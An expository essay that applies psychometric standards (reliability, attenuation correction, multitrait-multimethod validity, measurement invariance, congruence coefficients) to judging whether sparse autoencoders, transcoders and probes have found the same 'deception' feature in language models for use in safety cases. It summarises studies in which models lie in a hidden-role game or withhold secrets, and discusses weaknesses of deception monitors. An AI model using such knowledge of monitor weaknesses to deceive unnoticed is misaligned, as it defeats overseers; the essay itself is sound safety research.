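# When two interpretability methods have found the same feature: psychometric standards and what a safety case should require

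## What it means to say that two methods found the same feature

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and output. For language models, much of the work involves breaking the network's internal activity into components that a person can inspect and name, such as one that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, or another that is active on security flaws in code. Researchers have several methods for doing this, and two methods often yield components with the same name. Whether those components also reflect the same property of the model is a question about measurement. Psychologists have worked on such questions since the early twentieth century, because they also name things that nobody observes directly, such as intelligence or anxiety.

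Suppose a developer wants to argue that its model will not deceive users without being noticed. One team trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned components. The team labels one component "deception" and tests it on a collection of lies. A second team uses a different method, finds another component, also labels it "deception" and builds a monitor on it. The developer then cites the first team's tests as grounds for trusting the second team's monitor, but this inference is valid only if the two components capture the same thing.

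Published results suggest that a shared label is not enough to show that two methods found the same feature. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) identifies 112 "deception" components in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The study's prompts gave the model a random string, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it, so "deception" here means keeping a secret as instructed. Turning down the ten most frequent components made the model reveal the string in every case where it had previously withheld it. Turning the same components up changed 21% of the revealing answers into withholding ones, but it also changed half of the withholding answers into revealing ones, so it did not consistently increase withholding.

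In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a hidden-role game in which the model plays the villain and the other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models they tried gave a false answer at least once. In Google's Gemma, components with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of these lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning such components down to the minimum did not stop the lies. The team ran few trials and calls the findings preliminary.

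The two studies do not contradict each other, since they concern different models and different behaviours. The only component that DeLeeuw and colleagues saw activate reliably was labelled "secrecy in interactions", and the two components that Lim and colleagues found most central were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information". Perhaps both groups found something related to secrecy, but comparing the labels is not enough to tell.

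### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents each token by a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them, called an activation vector. Single entries rarely have a clear meaning, because the same entry is often large in unrelated contexts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, therefore starts from two hypotheses that much of the field shares. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than this space has dimensions, by using directions that are almost at right angles. Concepts then interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference stays small as long as few concepts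 are present at once.

If both hypotheses are right, it makes sense to look for a large dictionary of directions from which any one activation needs only a few. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the SAE as classical sparse coding, a technique familiar from images and audio, with network activations as the data. Write x for an activation vector. The encoder computes an activation strength for every entry i of the dictionary:

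hᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector of encoder weights, cᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its strength, together with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ hᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

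The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activation, with weight λ, and so drives most of the hᵢ to zero on any given input. (Some later designs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest activations.) The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because doubling dᵢ and halving hᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Without that factor, training could shrink the penalty just by rescaling. Other SAEs fix every direction at length one. Either way, the unit of a component's activation is a convention.

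A toy case makes this concrete. Let the activation have four entries, x = (3, 10, 8, 0.5), and let the dictionary have six components, with all constants at zero. On this input four components have activation zero. These are the other two:

| | Encoder weights | Activation on x | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 2 | (5/3, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
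| Component 5 | (0, 0, 1.25, 0) | 10 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 6, 8, 0) |

The contributions sum to (3, 10, 8, 0), which differs from x by 0.5 in the last entry. The squared error is 0.25, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so the loss is 1.75. Templeton and colleagues reconstructed activations in the same way, using dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million components. Fewer than 300 components were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

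The toy example also shows how a dictionary can misdescribe its model. A single component pointing along (3, 10, 8, 0) would reconstruct x just as well with an activation of about 13.2, for a loss of 1.57. If components 2 and 5 always occurred together in this proportion, training would favor the merged component, even if the model used the two parts separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that when two features always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

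That sentence needs separate words for what the SAE has learned and what is in the model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the first and "feature" for the second. A latent is one learned unit of the dictionary, made up of an activation function hᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. A feature is a property of the model's representations or behaviour that one or more latents may capture. Many researchers, including Templeton and colleagues, call the learned units themselves "features", which makes it hard even to ask whether a unit corresponds to anything in the model.

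A latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and the two can differ. In the toy example, the encoder weights of component 2 lie along the first entry only, while its decoder direction leans more towards the second. The cosine between them is 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.8 for public SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and clearly lower values for Llama-3.1-8B. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how such a mismatch can result in a latent whose decoder direction is exactly right but which almost never becomes active, because other latents fill the few active places. Someone who compares only decoder directions would still report a match.

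A feature also may not correspond to exactly one latent. It may split across several latents, or a more specific latent may absorb part of it. For example, a latent for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent already covers that word. Suvorikova and colleagues list four ways to compare two latents (by their directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output and verbal explanations) and point out that these comparisons can give conflicting results.

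### Other methods that yield a "deception" direction

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but a different target. An SAE reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder imitates what part of the network does with them (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). It takes the input to a layer's feed-forward block, or MLP, and predicts the block's output through a sparse set of latents. A transcoder usually covers one layer, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also describes a cross-layer kind, whose latents help to predict the outputs of all later MLPs.

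A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, or for two models. Each latent has a single activation strength but a separate decoder direction for every layer or model it covers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, contrasts this with an earlier approach that counted a feature as the same across layers if its direction stayed the same. In a crosscoder, a feature is the same if it is active on the same data, even if its direction changes. Anyone who builds a crosscoder has therefore chosen a criterion for sameness before training starts.

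To train a linear probe, researchers collect activations from texts labelled as having or lacking some property and fit a linear classifier, often by logistic regression. The classifier's weights form a direction, and projecting a new activation onto it gives a score. A difference-of-means direction is simpler. It is the average activation of the texts with the property minus the average of those without it.

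These last two look like near-duplicates. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) computed both for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the same 306 true statements, each following a prompt for either an honest or a deceptive assistant. Both directions separated held-out examples of this sort perfectly. They then added directions of each kind to the model's activations as it processed honest transcripts, and measured how far its own yes-or-no verdict on deception shifted, on a scale where 1 is the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. At the greatest strength, the difference of means shifted the verdict by 1.53 and the logistic direction by 0.13. Subtracting the difference of means shifted it by −0.23, as one would expect, but subtracting the logistic direction shifted it by +0.37, towards "deceptive". On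 a second set of scenarios the two again shifted the verdict in opposite ways, though by less than a tenth of the gap. So the two directions detected deception equally well on familiar data but were not interchangeable in an intervention.

Distributed alignment search starts from a hypothesis about the computation. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) first write down a small causal model of a task. One task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, and its causal model has one variable for "the first pair is equal" and one for "the second pair is equal". The method then learns a rotation of the activation space in which certain coordinates act as these variables. To test it, the researchers run the network on two inputs, replace the coordinates in one run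 with those from the other, and check whether the output changes as the causal model predicts. In a small network, it always did. The same was true in a second task, where the variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But there the coordinates turned out to hold the identities of the two words, not the relation between them, so the perfect score had not established what the coordinates represented.

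*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), treats alignment search and SAEs as alternative ways of dividing up the same hidden vector. Probes, differences of means and alignment search all look for something the researcher specifies in advance, whereas SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders produce latents that the researcher names afterwards. A probe and a latent can therefore both be called "deception" even though only the probe was trained to find it.

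### The psychologist's factor model

Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires. They record a person's answers to, say, twenty questions about worry, sleep and restlessness, and suppose that a few unobserved traits lie behind them. In the common factor model, which *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) traces to Charles Spearman's work of 1904, the answer to question j is a weighted sum of traits plus error:

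yⱼ = mⱼ + aⱼ₁t₁ + … + aⱼₖtₖ + eⱼ

The t's are the person's levels on k traits, the a's (called loadings) are how strongly the answer to question j depends on each trait, mⱼ is the average answer, and eⱼ is the error. This formula is nearly the same as the decoder equation. A person corresponds to one input, an answer to one entry of the activation vector, a loading to one entry of a decoder direction, and eⱼ to the reconstruction error.

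Factor analysis and SAEs share more than the form of their equations. In both, the researcher observes only the left-hand side and infers the rest. Neither traits nor latents have a natural unit. Doubling every trait score and halving every loading, for example, leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The researcher also has to decide how many traits or latents to allow. Both methods give up some fit for readability. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between sparse loadings and the amount of common variance explained, much like the one that λ governs in an SAE.

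However, the feature is the counterpart of the trait, and a latent's activation is closer to a person's estimated score on that trait. The factor model assumes that a trait causes a person's answers, but a latent's activation does not cause the activation vector, because the encoder computes it from that vector. "Same latent" therefore differs from "same feature" as much as "same test score" differs from "same trait".

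The models also differ in ways that affect how many of the psychologist's methods apply to SAEs. Factor analysts look for fewer traits than questions. Ordinary autoencoders similarly compress data, and are likened to principal component analysis in *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs. An SAE, by contrast, usually has more latents than the activation has entries. Many different combinations of latents can therefore reproduce the same activation, and only the sparsity requirement selects one of them.

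Sparsity also means something different in factor analysis than in an SAE. In a sparse factor solution, each question depends on few traits, but every person still has a score on every trait. *Controlling for sparsity in sparse factor analysis models* (2020) describes the standard model as one in which all data points share all factors. In an SAE, each input uses few latents, but a single latent may contribute to every entry of the activation. Statistics that assume a spread of scores across the whole population fit badly when a latent is zero on nearly every token.

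Psychologists usually treat the error term eⱼ as noise specific to one question. An SAE's error, which is up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, may contain things that the model uses but the dictionary lacks.

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over psychometricians because they can switch off one component and watch what the model does next. Nobody can set a person's anxiety to zero and leave everything else as it was. In the toy example, switching off component 2 means subtracting its contribution, which turns x into (0, 6, 8, 0.5). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, advises keeping what the reconstruction leaves out, here the 0.5, because otherwise the measured effect mixes the edit with the damage from imperfect reconstruction. It also warns against reading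 too much into an edit that works. In one case it discusses, the edited direction had two parts. One tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. Editing along that direction changed the answer by a route that the unedited model did not use.

### Why the reader of a safety case should care

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks for advanced models, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. The paper argues that much of this work has drifted from established practice.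 For example, it criticises a template by researchers at the AI Security Institute for supporting a claim about cyberattack risk directly with evidence, without the argument that should connect the two. The same mistake is easy to make with claims about features. If a safety case claims that a model was not deceiving anyone, and its evidence is that a deception latent did not activate, it still needs an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

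The reader of a safety case, whether a regulator or a company's own board, has to make a decision about the model. A property of the SAE's training recipe matters to that reader only if it reveals something about the model, and sometimes it doesn't. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) re-examined crosscoder latents that seemed to exist only in the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B and found that most were by-products of the sparsity penalty. A developer who had listed these by-products as things the model acquired in chat tuning would have mistaken effects of the crosscoder's training for changes in the model.

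Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recall the ambitious hope that a dictionary of all a model's features might let researchers check that "a model will never lie". This check assumes that there is one correct list of features and that the method finds it. They found that training from a different random starting point produces a partly different set of latents, which counts against at least the second assumption.

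More modest claims need less evidence. A monitor that catches lies is useful even if several other directions would also work, and Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a feature can help to control a model even when the account of its mechanism is wrong. But modest claims still need evidence about the particular direction in use. If the developer's two "deception" components capture different things, the first team's tests are not evidence for the second team's monitor. If the components agree only because both teams took their examples of lies from the same prompts, the developer is counting one piece of evidence twice.

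## The tests psychologists use to show that two instruments measure one thing

Whether two questionnaires measure the same thing depends partly on what somebody wants to do with the scores. Two anxiety scales can rank patients in the same order and still disagree about who needs treatment. Psychometricians have therefore worked out separate conditions for separate uses. Most of them start from the factor model of the previous section, cut down to a single score and a single construct:

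score = intercept + loading × construct + error

In symbols, a person's score is X = m + a·t + e, where t is the person's level on the construct, such as anxiety. The loading a is how many points the score rises when t rises by one unit. The intercept m is the average score of people at t = 0, and e is random error that averages zero and is unrelated to t. An instrument is then described by its intercept, its loading and the spread of its errors.

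A researcher can compare these numbers between two instruments used on one population, or between two populations given the same instrument. Each comparison has its own series of increasingly strict conditions, and meeting those for one does not imply meeting those for the other.

### Two instruments in one population

Jöreskog (1971), in *Statistical Analysis of Sets of Congeneric Tests*, gave methods for fitting models of congeneric, tau-equivalent and parallel tests to data. Congeneric tests measure the same construct, and tau-equivalent and parallel tests are special cases that have more in common.

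| Level | What the two instruments share | What a user may do |
|---|---|---|
| Congeneric | The construct | Compare how they rank people, allowing for error |
| Tau-equivalent | Also the loading and the intercept | Compare or average their scores, because each person's expected score is the same on both |
| Parallel | Also the error variance | Use either in place of the other, even with a cut-off |

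A small example shows how much can go wrong between the levels. Let the construct be standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Instrument A has intercept 0, loading 1 and errors with standard deviation 0.5. Instrument B is identical except that its scores run half a point lower, and its errors are independent of A's:

A = t + e₁  B = t − 0.5 + e₂

Each score has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The errors are independent, so the two scores share only t, and their covariance is 1. Their correlation is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8, which falls short of 1 only because of random error. The correction described below raises it to 1, so by this standard A and B measure exactly the same thing.

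Suppose a clinic treats everyone who scores above 2. The standard deviation of each score is √1.25 (about 1.12), so the cut-off is 1.79 standard deviations above A's mean but 2.24 above B's. The clinic would therefore treat 3.7% of people if it used A and 1.3% if it used B. A person whose true level is exactly 2 would have a 50% chance of being treated with A as the test and a 16% chance with B. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference, because its formula subtracts each instrument's mean.

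A and B have the same loading and differ only in their intercepts, so they are "essentially tau-equivalent". The clinic can fix the problem by lowering B's cut-off to 1.5. The instruments are then parallel in effect, and each flags 3.7% of people. But even parallel instruments can disagree about most of the individuals near the top of the scale. B flags only about 47% of the people A flags, because few people score that high and measurement error determines the result in many close cases.

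Two instruments with equal intercepts and loadings can still flag different numbers of people at the same cut-off. Suppose a third instrument, C, has the same intercept and loading as A, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1, twice that of A's. A and C are tau-equivalent, and each person has the same expected score on both. At a cut-off of 2, C flags 7.9% of people, more than twice as many as A, because its larger errors lift more people with expected scores below 2 above the cut-off.

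### Correcting a correlation for error

The correction that turned 0.8 into 1.0 goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904. It uses each instrument's reliability, the share of its score variance that comes from the construct:

reliability = a²·Var(t) / (a²·Var(t) + Var(e))

For A and B this is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and for C it is 1/2 = 0.5. Let the two instruments measure constructs that correlate at ρ, which is 1 if they are the same construct. If the errors are independent of the constructs and of each other, they add to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance. The observed correlation is then

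r = ρ × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

and dividing by the square root gives an estimate of ρ. This is the correction for attenuation. The formula also sets a ceiling on the observed correlation, because ρ cannot exceed 1. The ceiling for A and C is √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63. A researcher who demanded a correlation of 0.8 before accepting that two instruments measure one construct would reject A and C whatever the truth.

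In practice nobody knows the reliabilities and researchers have to estimate them, usually by measuring twice. The website Mechanistic Validity, which applies measurement theory to interpretability, repeats the thresholds that psychologists commonly take from a 1978 textbook by Jum Nunnally. A reliability below 0.5 is too low for any conclusion, 0.7 is acceptable, and 0.9 is high enough to interpret small differences. The site notes that these are not universal laws. It also gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test made n times as long:

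new reliability = n·R / (1 + (n − 1)·R)

where R is the present reliability. If a score has a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts, doubling the prompts should raise it to 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. This assumes that the new prompts are of the same sort as the old ones.

Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If the clinic used A on a group whose anxiety had a standard deviation of 0.5, half as large as before, the construct variance would be 0.25, equal to the error variance, and A's reliability would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 even though the questionnaire was the same. It is therefore wrong to correct a correlation from one population using a reliability from another.

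The more serious weakness is that the correction assumes independent errors. If two questionnaires both give higher scores to people who agree with every statement, they share part of their "error", which raises their correlation. The correction then inflates it further, sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 between two instruments with estimated reliabilities of 0.5 becomes 1.2. A researcher who gets 1.2 can tell that an assumption has failed or that an estimate is poor, but the same problems can go unnoticed when the result is a plausible value such as 0.95.

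Modern software estimates the corrected correlation and tests it in one step. TIBCO's *Example 12*, from a statistics package's manual, takes two tests, each with two congeneric forms, and examines whether they measure the same trait. The four forms supply ten variances and covariances. A model with two correlated traits has nine parameters (four loadings, four error variances and one correlation). Fixing the correlation at 1 removes one parameter, and if the fit then becomes clearly worse, the tests measure different traits. With only one form of each test, researchers could not distinguish a low correlation between traits from large errors. But a second form does not remove the problem of shared methods, which requires a different design.

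### Agreement that comes from the method

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe that every test combines a trait with a method. Scores can vary with the content of the questions, but also with features of the procedure that would be present whatever trait it was meant to measure. A researcher who studies only one trait with one pair of tests cannot tell which of these explains the tests' agreement. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise measuring several traits by several methods and correlating all the measures with one another.

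Their paper illustrates this with invented data on three traits and three methods. The excerpt below covers the first two methods. A, B and C are the traits, and the digit is the method. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between two methods that measure the same trait are in italics.

| | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.89) | | | | | |
| B1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | |
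| C1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | |
| A2 | *0.57* | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | |
| B2 | 0.22 | *0.57* | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | |
| C2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | *0.46* | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

Campbell and Fiske read such a matrix by four criteria:

1. The italic values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is convergent validity.
2. Each italic value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between tests that share neither trait nor method. Here 0.57 exceeds 0.22, 0.09 and 0.11.
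3. A test should correlate more with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. A1 passes, since 0.57 is above 0.51 and 0.38. A2 fails, since its correlation with B2 is 0.68.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method measures them.

The last three criteria concern discriminant validity and guard against tests that correlate with everything. The matrix also gives a rough measure of how much the method contributes to a correlation. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when method 1 measures both and at 0.22 when the methods differ. The difference is the share that comes from the method, provided that the tests are about equally reliable. An unreliable test has low correlations with everything, which can distort this difference. Marsh and colleagues have proposed an extended version of the framework that uses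 latent correlations to remove measurement error from the comparison.

Real data did worse than the invented data. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the reliabilities of the ratings. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with the same children's courtesy scores on a word-association test. The ratings seem to have mostly captured whether the classmates liked the child. In a later study by Burwen and Campbell, interview and checklist measures of attitude to one's boss correlated at −0.10. Within the interviews, attitudes to one's father and to one's boss correlated at 0.64, which on its own might have passed for evidence of a general attitude to authority.

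A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. Three subtests of a "social intelligence" test correlated modestly with one another, at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated at least as highly with several subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social and abstract content as the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity. Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the researcher set out to measure.

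The paper also treats reliability and validity as two ends of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. By this standard, agreement between two SAE runs that differ only in their seed can be evidence of reliability but is very little evidence of validity.

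Mechanistic Validity turns the criteria into a strict ordering for circuits, which are groups of model components that together perform a task. Two methods' results for the same circuit should agree most, one method's results for different circuits should agree less, and results that share neither method nor circuit should agree least. Campbell and Fiske would have welcomed such results, but they thought that in most tests of individual differences, two methods' results for the same trait did not agree more than one method's results for different traits. In practice, they wrote, perhaps the most one can hope for is trait-specific agreement beyond the agreement due to shared methods.

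### When one test can replace another

Testing companies need more than agreement, because they give different versions of an exam to different people and treat the scores as interchangeable. In 2000 Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five requirements for doing this. The tests must measure the same construct, and they must be equally reliable. The conversion between scores must be symmetric, so that converting a score and then converting it back returns the original. Test-takers must have no reason to prefer one version over the other. The conversion must also be the same in every subpopulation.

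Instruments A and B meet these requirements once the user adds half a point to every B score. A and C do not, even though they measure the same construct on the same scale, because C is less reliable. A strong candidate should prefer A, which is less likely to give an unluckily low score, while a weak one should prefer C. The conversion between A and C also depends on who takes the tests. Under a common method, which matches the means and standard deviations of the two scores, one point on C is worth 0.79 points on A in the original population. If the construct's standard deviation were twice as large, one point on C would be worth 0.92 points on A. Unequal reliability is therefore enough to make a conversion fail in a new population.

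### One instrument in two populations

The second ladder concerns a single instrument whose workings may change from one population to another. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines measurement invariance for scores x, a construct level t and a group v by the condition

F(x | t, v) = F(x | t)

where F is the distribution of the scores. Among people at the same level of the construct, knowing someone's group must tell you nothing further about their likely score. The groups may still differ in how much of the construct they have.

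Researchers usually test this condition through the factor model, one set of parameters at a time. Meredith calls the top two levels "strong" and "strict", though later writers usually call the strong level "scalar".

| Level | What is equal in both populations | What a user may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on the construct, and with which sign | Only the structure |
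| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences within each population, and how the construct relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Population averages |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Individuals from different populations, including at a cut-off |

The reason that averages need equal intercepts follows from the equation. If the loading a is the same in both populations, the difference between their average scores is

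(m₁ − m₂) + a × (difference in average construct level)

and only the second part is about the construct. Suppose that one questionnaire works like instrument A in one country and like instrument B in another, perhaps because of a translation. The second country then appears half a point less anxious even if its people are equally anxious, and a cut-off of 2 flags a third as many of them.

The two ladders are independent. Suppose two questionnaires are parallel in one country, and a change of wording in a second country lowers scores on both by half a point. The questionnaires are still parallel there and agree with each other as well as before, but comparing scores between the countries gives the wrong difference on both, and their agreement cannot reveal the error.

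Strict invariance matters when someone makes decisions about individuals. Meredith's example is choosing applicants by test score. If the errors are larger in one group, equally qualified people have different chances. In the running example, an applicant whose true level is 1.5 has a 16% chance of passing a cut-off of 2 when errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a 31% chance when the standard deviation is 1. Meredith concludes that strict invariance is "essential" for practical users of tests, but that a scientist can learn something at any level of invariance, provided that the differences make theoretical sense. But Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for any comparison of constructs across groups.

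When researchers pool groups and ignore the differences between them, those differences can appear as an extra factor. This happened in Meredith's data from twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, all in their early fifties. Three factors fitted the data well when the model let some intercepts differ between the sexes, but forcing the intercepts to be equal made the fit clearly worse. Meredith attributed the difference on the Information test, for example, to the men's longer education. When Meredith pooled everyone and left out sex, three factors no longer fitted well and a fourth improved the fit. That factor was "essentially uninterpretable" to anyone who did not know that it reflected the difference between the sexes.

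Loadings can differ between groups even when the instrument works the same way for everyone. Meredith describes scores that follow an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A group in the middle has a higher loading than a group near either end, because the analysis fits a straight line to a different stretch of the curve for each group. This could easily happen with SAE latents, whose activation is flat at zero until the input passes a threshold. The factor model alone also cannot distinguish a biased question from a real group difference in something that only that question measures. Researchers have to test every grouping that matters to their use, because invariance between men and women does not guarantee invariance between younger and older women.

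### Comparing loadings, and how rotation can create agreement

Long before such models were practical, psychologists compared two factors simply by lining up their loadings. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of question i on the two factors,

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between two factors' lists of loadings, which SAE researchers also compute for two decoder directions. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) traces the coefficient's popularity to cut-offs that Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge published in 2006. Values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as fair similarity, and at 0.95 or above the two factors count as equal. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge asked practitioners of factor analysis to judge how similar pairs of factors were,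 then compared those judgments with the coefficients. The cut-offs therefore reflect when experts would give two factors the same interpretation, not a calculation of the errors that a user would make by treating the factors as one.

The coefficient is known to be biased upward when most loadings share a sign. For example, four questions might have loadings of (0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3) on one factor and (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7) on the other. The first factor emphasises the first two questions and the second emphasises the last two. The ordinary correlation between the two lists is −1, but φ is 0.72. Lovik and colleagues cite a similar case in which no reordering of an all-positive list could bring the coefficient below 0.67.

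Lovik and colleagues also tested how well cut-offs work when the right answer is known. From a Belgian personality survey of 7,533 people, they drew 1,000 overlapping samples, with one person per family, and extracted five factors from each. The same five traits should appear every time. The factors came out in a different order in 449 of the samples, so the researchers had to match them. Correctly matched pairs had coefficients from 0.47 to almost 1, and many would have failed a cut-off of 0.80. The researchers concluded that no single cut-off would have worked throughout. For matching, they suggest a version of the coefficient that uses the absolute value of each product. It made fewer mistakes in this survey when signs had flipped, but it can also create false matches.

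Matching becomes much less trustworthy if the researcher may adjust one set of factors first. The factor model allows this because replacing the factors with suitable mixtures of themselves, and changing the loadings to compensate, leaves every predicted answer the same. Factor analysts use this freedom to rotate one solution as close as possible to a target, such as another study's loadings. This method, called Procrustes rotation, makes the congruence coefficient as large as it can be. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that text embeddings have the same freedom, because under common assumptions the data determine them only up to a rotation.

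In 1967 the psychologist John Horn showed the danger by rotating factors from random data towards a pattern that a theory predicted. The result looked like support for the theory. This can happen because the researcher may mix the factors freely. If a random target has one loading for each of n questions, the best mixture of k random factors has an average squared cosine of k/n with it. With 12 questions, 3 factors give a coefficient of about 0.5, 9 factors give about 0.87, which counts as fair similarity, and 12 factors give a perfect match. SAE dictionaries are usually large enough for free mixing to reproduce any target.

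A high coefficient after rotation therefore means little without knowing how high a coefficient chance would produce. *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* (Korth and Tucker, 1975) provides this baseline for one matching method by applying it to random factor patterns. A fixed threshold like 0.95 cannot replace the baseline, which changes with the number of questions, the number of factors and how much freedom the matching method allows.

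### Deciding whether invariance holds

Most researchers now test invariance by fitting a series of models. The first lets loadings and intercepts differ between the groups, the second forces the loadings to be equal, and the third also forces the intercepts to be equal. If a step makes the fit much worse, invariance fails at that level, but it is hard to decide how much worse the fit must be.

The traditional test of invariance uses chi-square, which measures a model's misfit. For a correct model, chi-square should on average equal the degrees of freedom, the number of observed quantities minus the number of fitted parameters. In a large sample, however, the test rejects invariance over differences too small to matter. In 2002 Cheung and Rensvold proposed using the comparative fit index (CFI) instead. CFI compares the researcher's model with one that treats the questions as unrelated, and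 measures how much of the second model's misfit the researcher's model removes. Cheung and Rensvold accept invariance if CFI falls by no more than 0.01. Chen's 2007 rule has the same limit for large samples and also requires the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) to rise by less than 0.015. For small samples, Chen's limits are stricter, at 0.005 for CFI and 0.010 for RMSEA.

All of these numbers come from computer simulations with two groups. Cheung and Rensvold generated data for which invariance held and observed how far the indices fell by chance. A cutoff set this way limits false alarms, but it does not show how large a difference the rule will miss. Chen also simulated groups with known differences. Meade, Johnson and Braddy did the same in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, and found that a much smaller change in CFI,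 0.002, generally worked well as a cutoff.

The choice of criterion can decide the result. Suppose the model without relations among the questions has a chi-square 5,000 above its degrees of freedom. The model with free loadings has a chi-square of 100 on 50 degrees of freedom, so its CFI is 1 − 50/5000 = 0.990. With equal loadings, chi-square is 130 on 60 degrees of freedom, and CFI is 0.986. The drop of 0.004 passes the 0.01 rule but fails the 0.002 rule, and the chi-square test rejects equality with a p-value just below 0.001. None of these criteria measures what a user of the scores cares about, such as how many people a cut-off misclassifies. The 0.01 rule is also a poor guide to differences in intercepts when the questions have right-or-wrong answers. The simulations used two groups, far fewer than in comparisons of dozens of countries.

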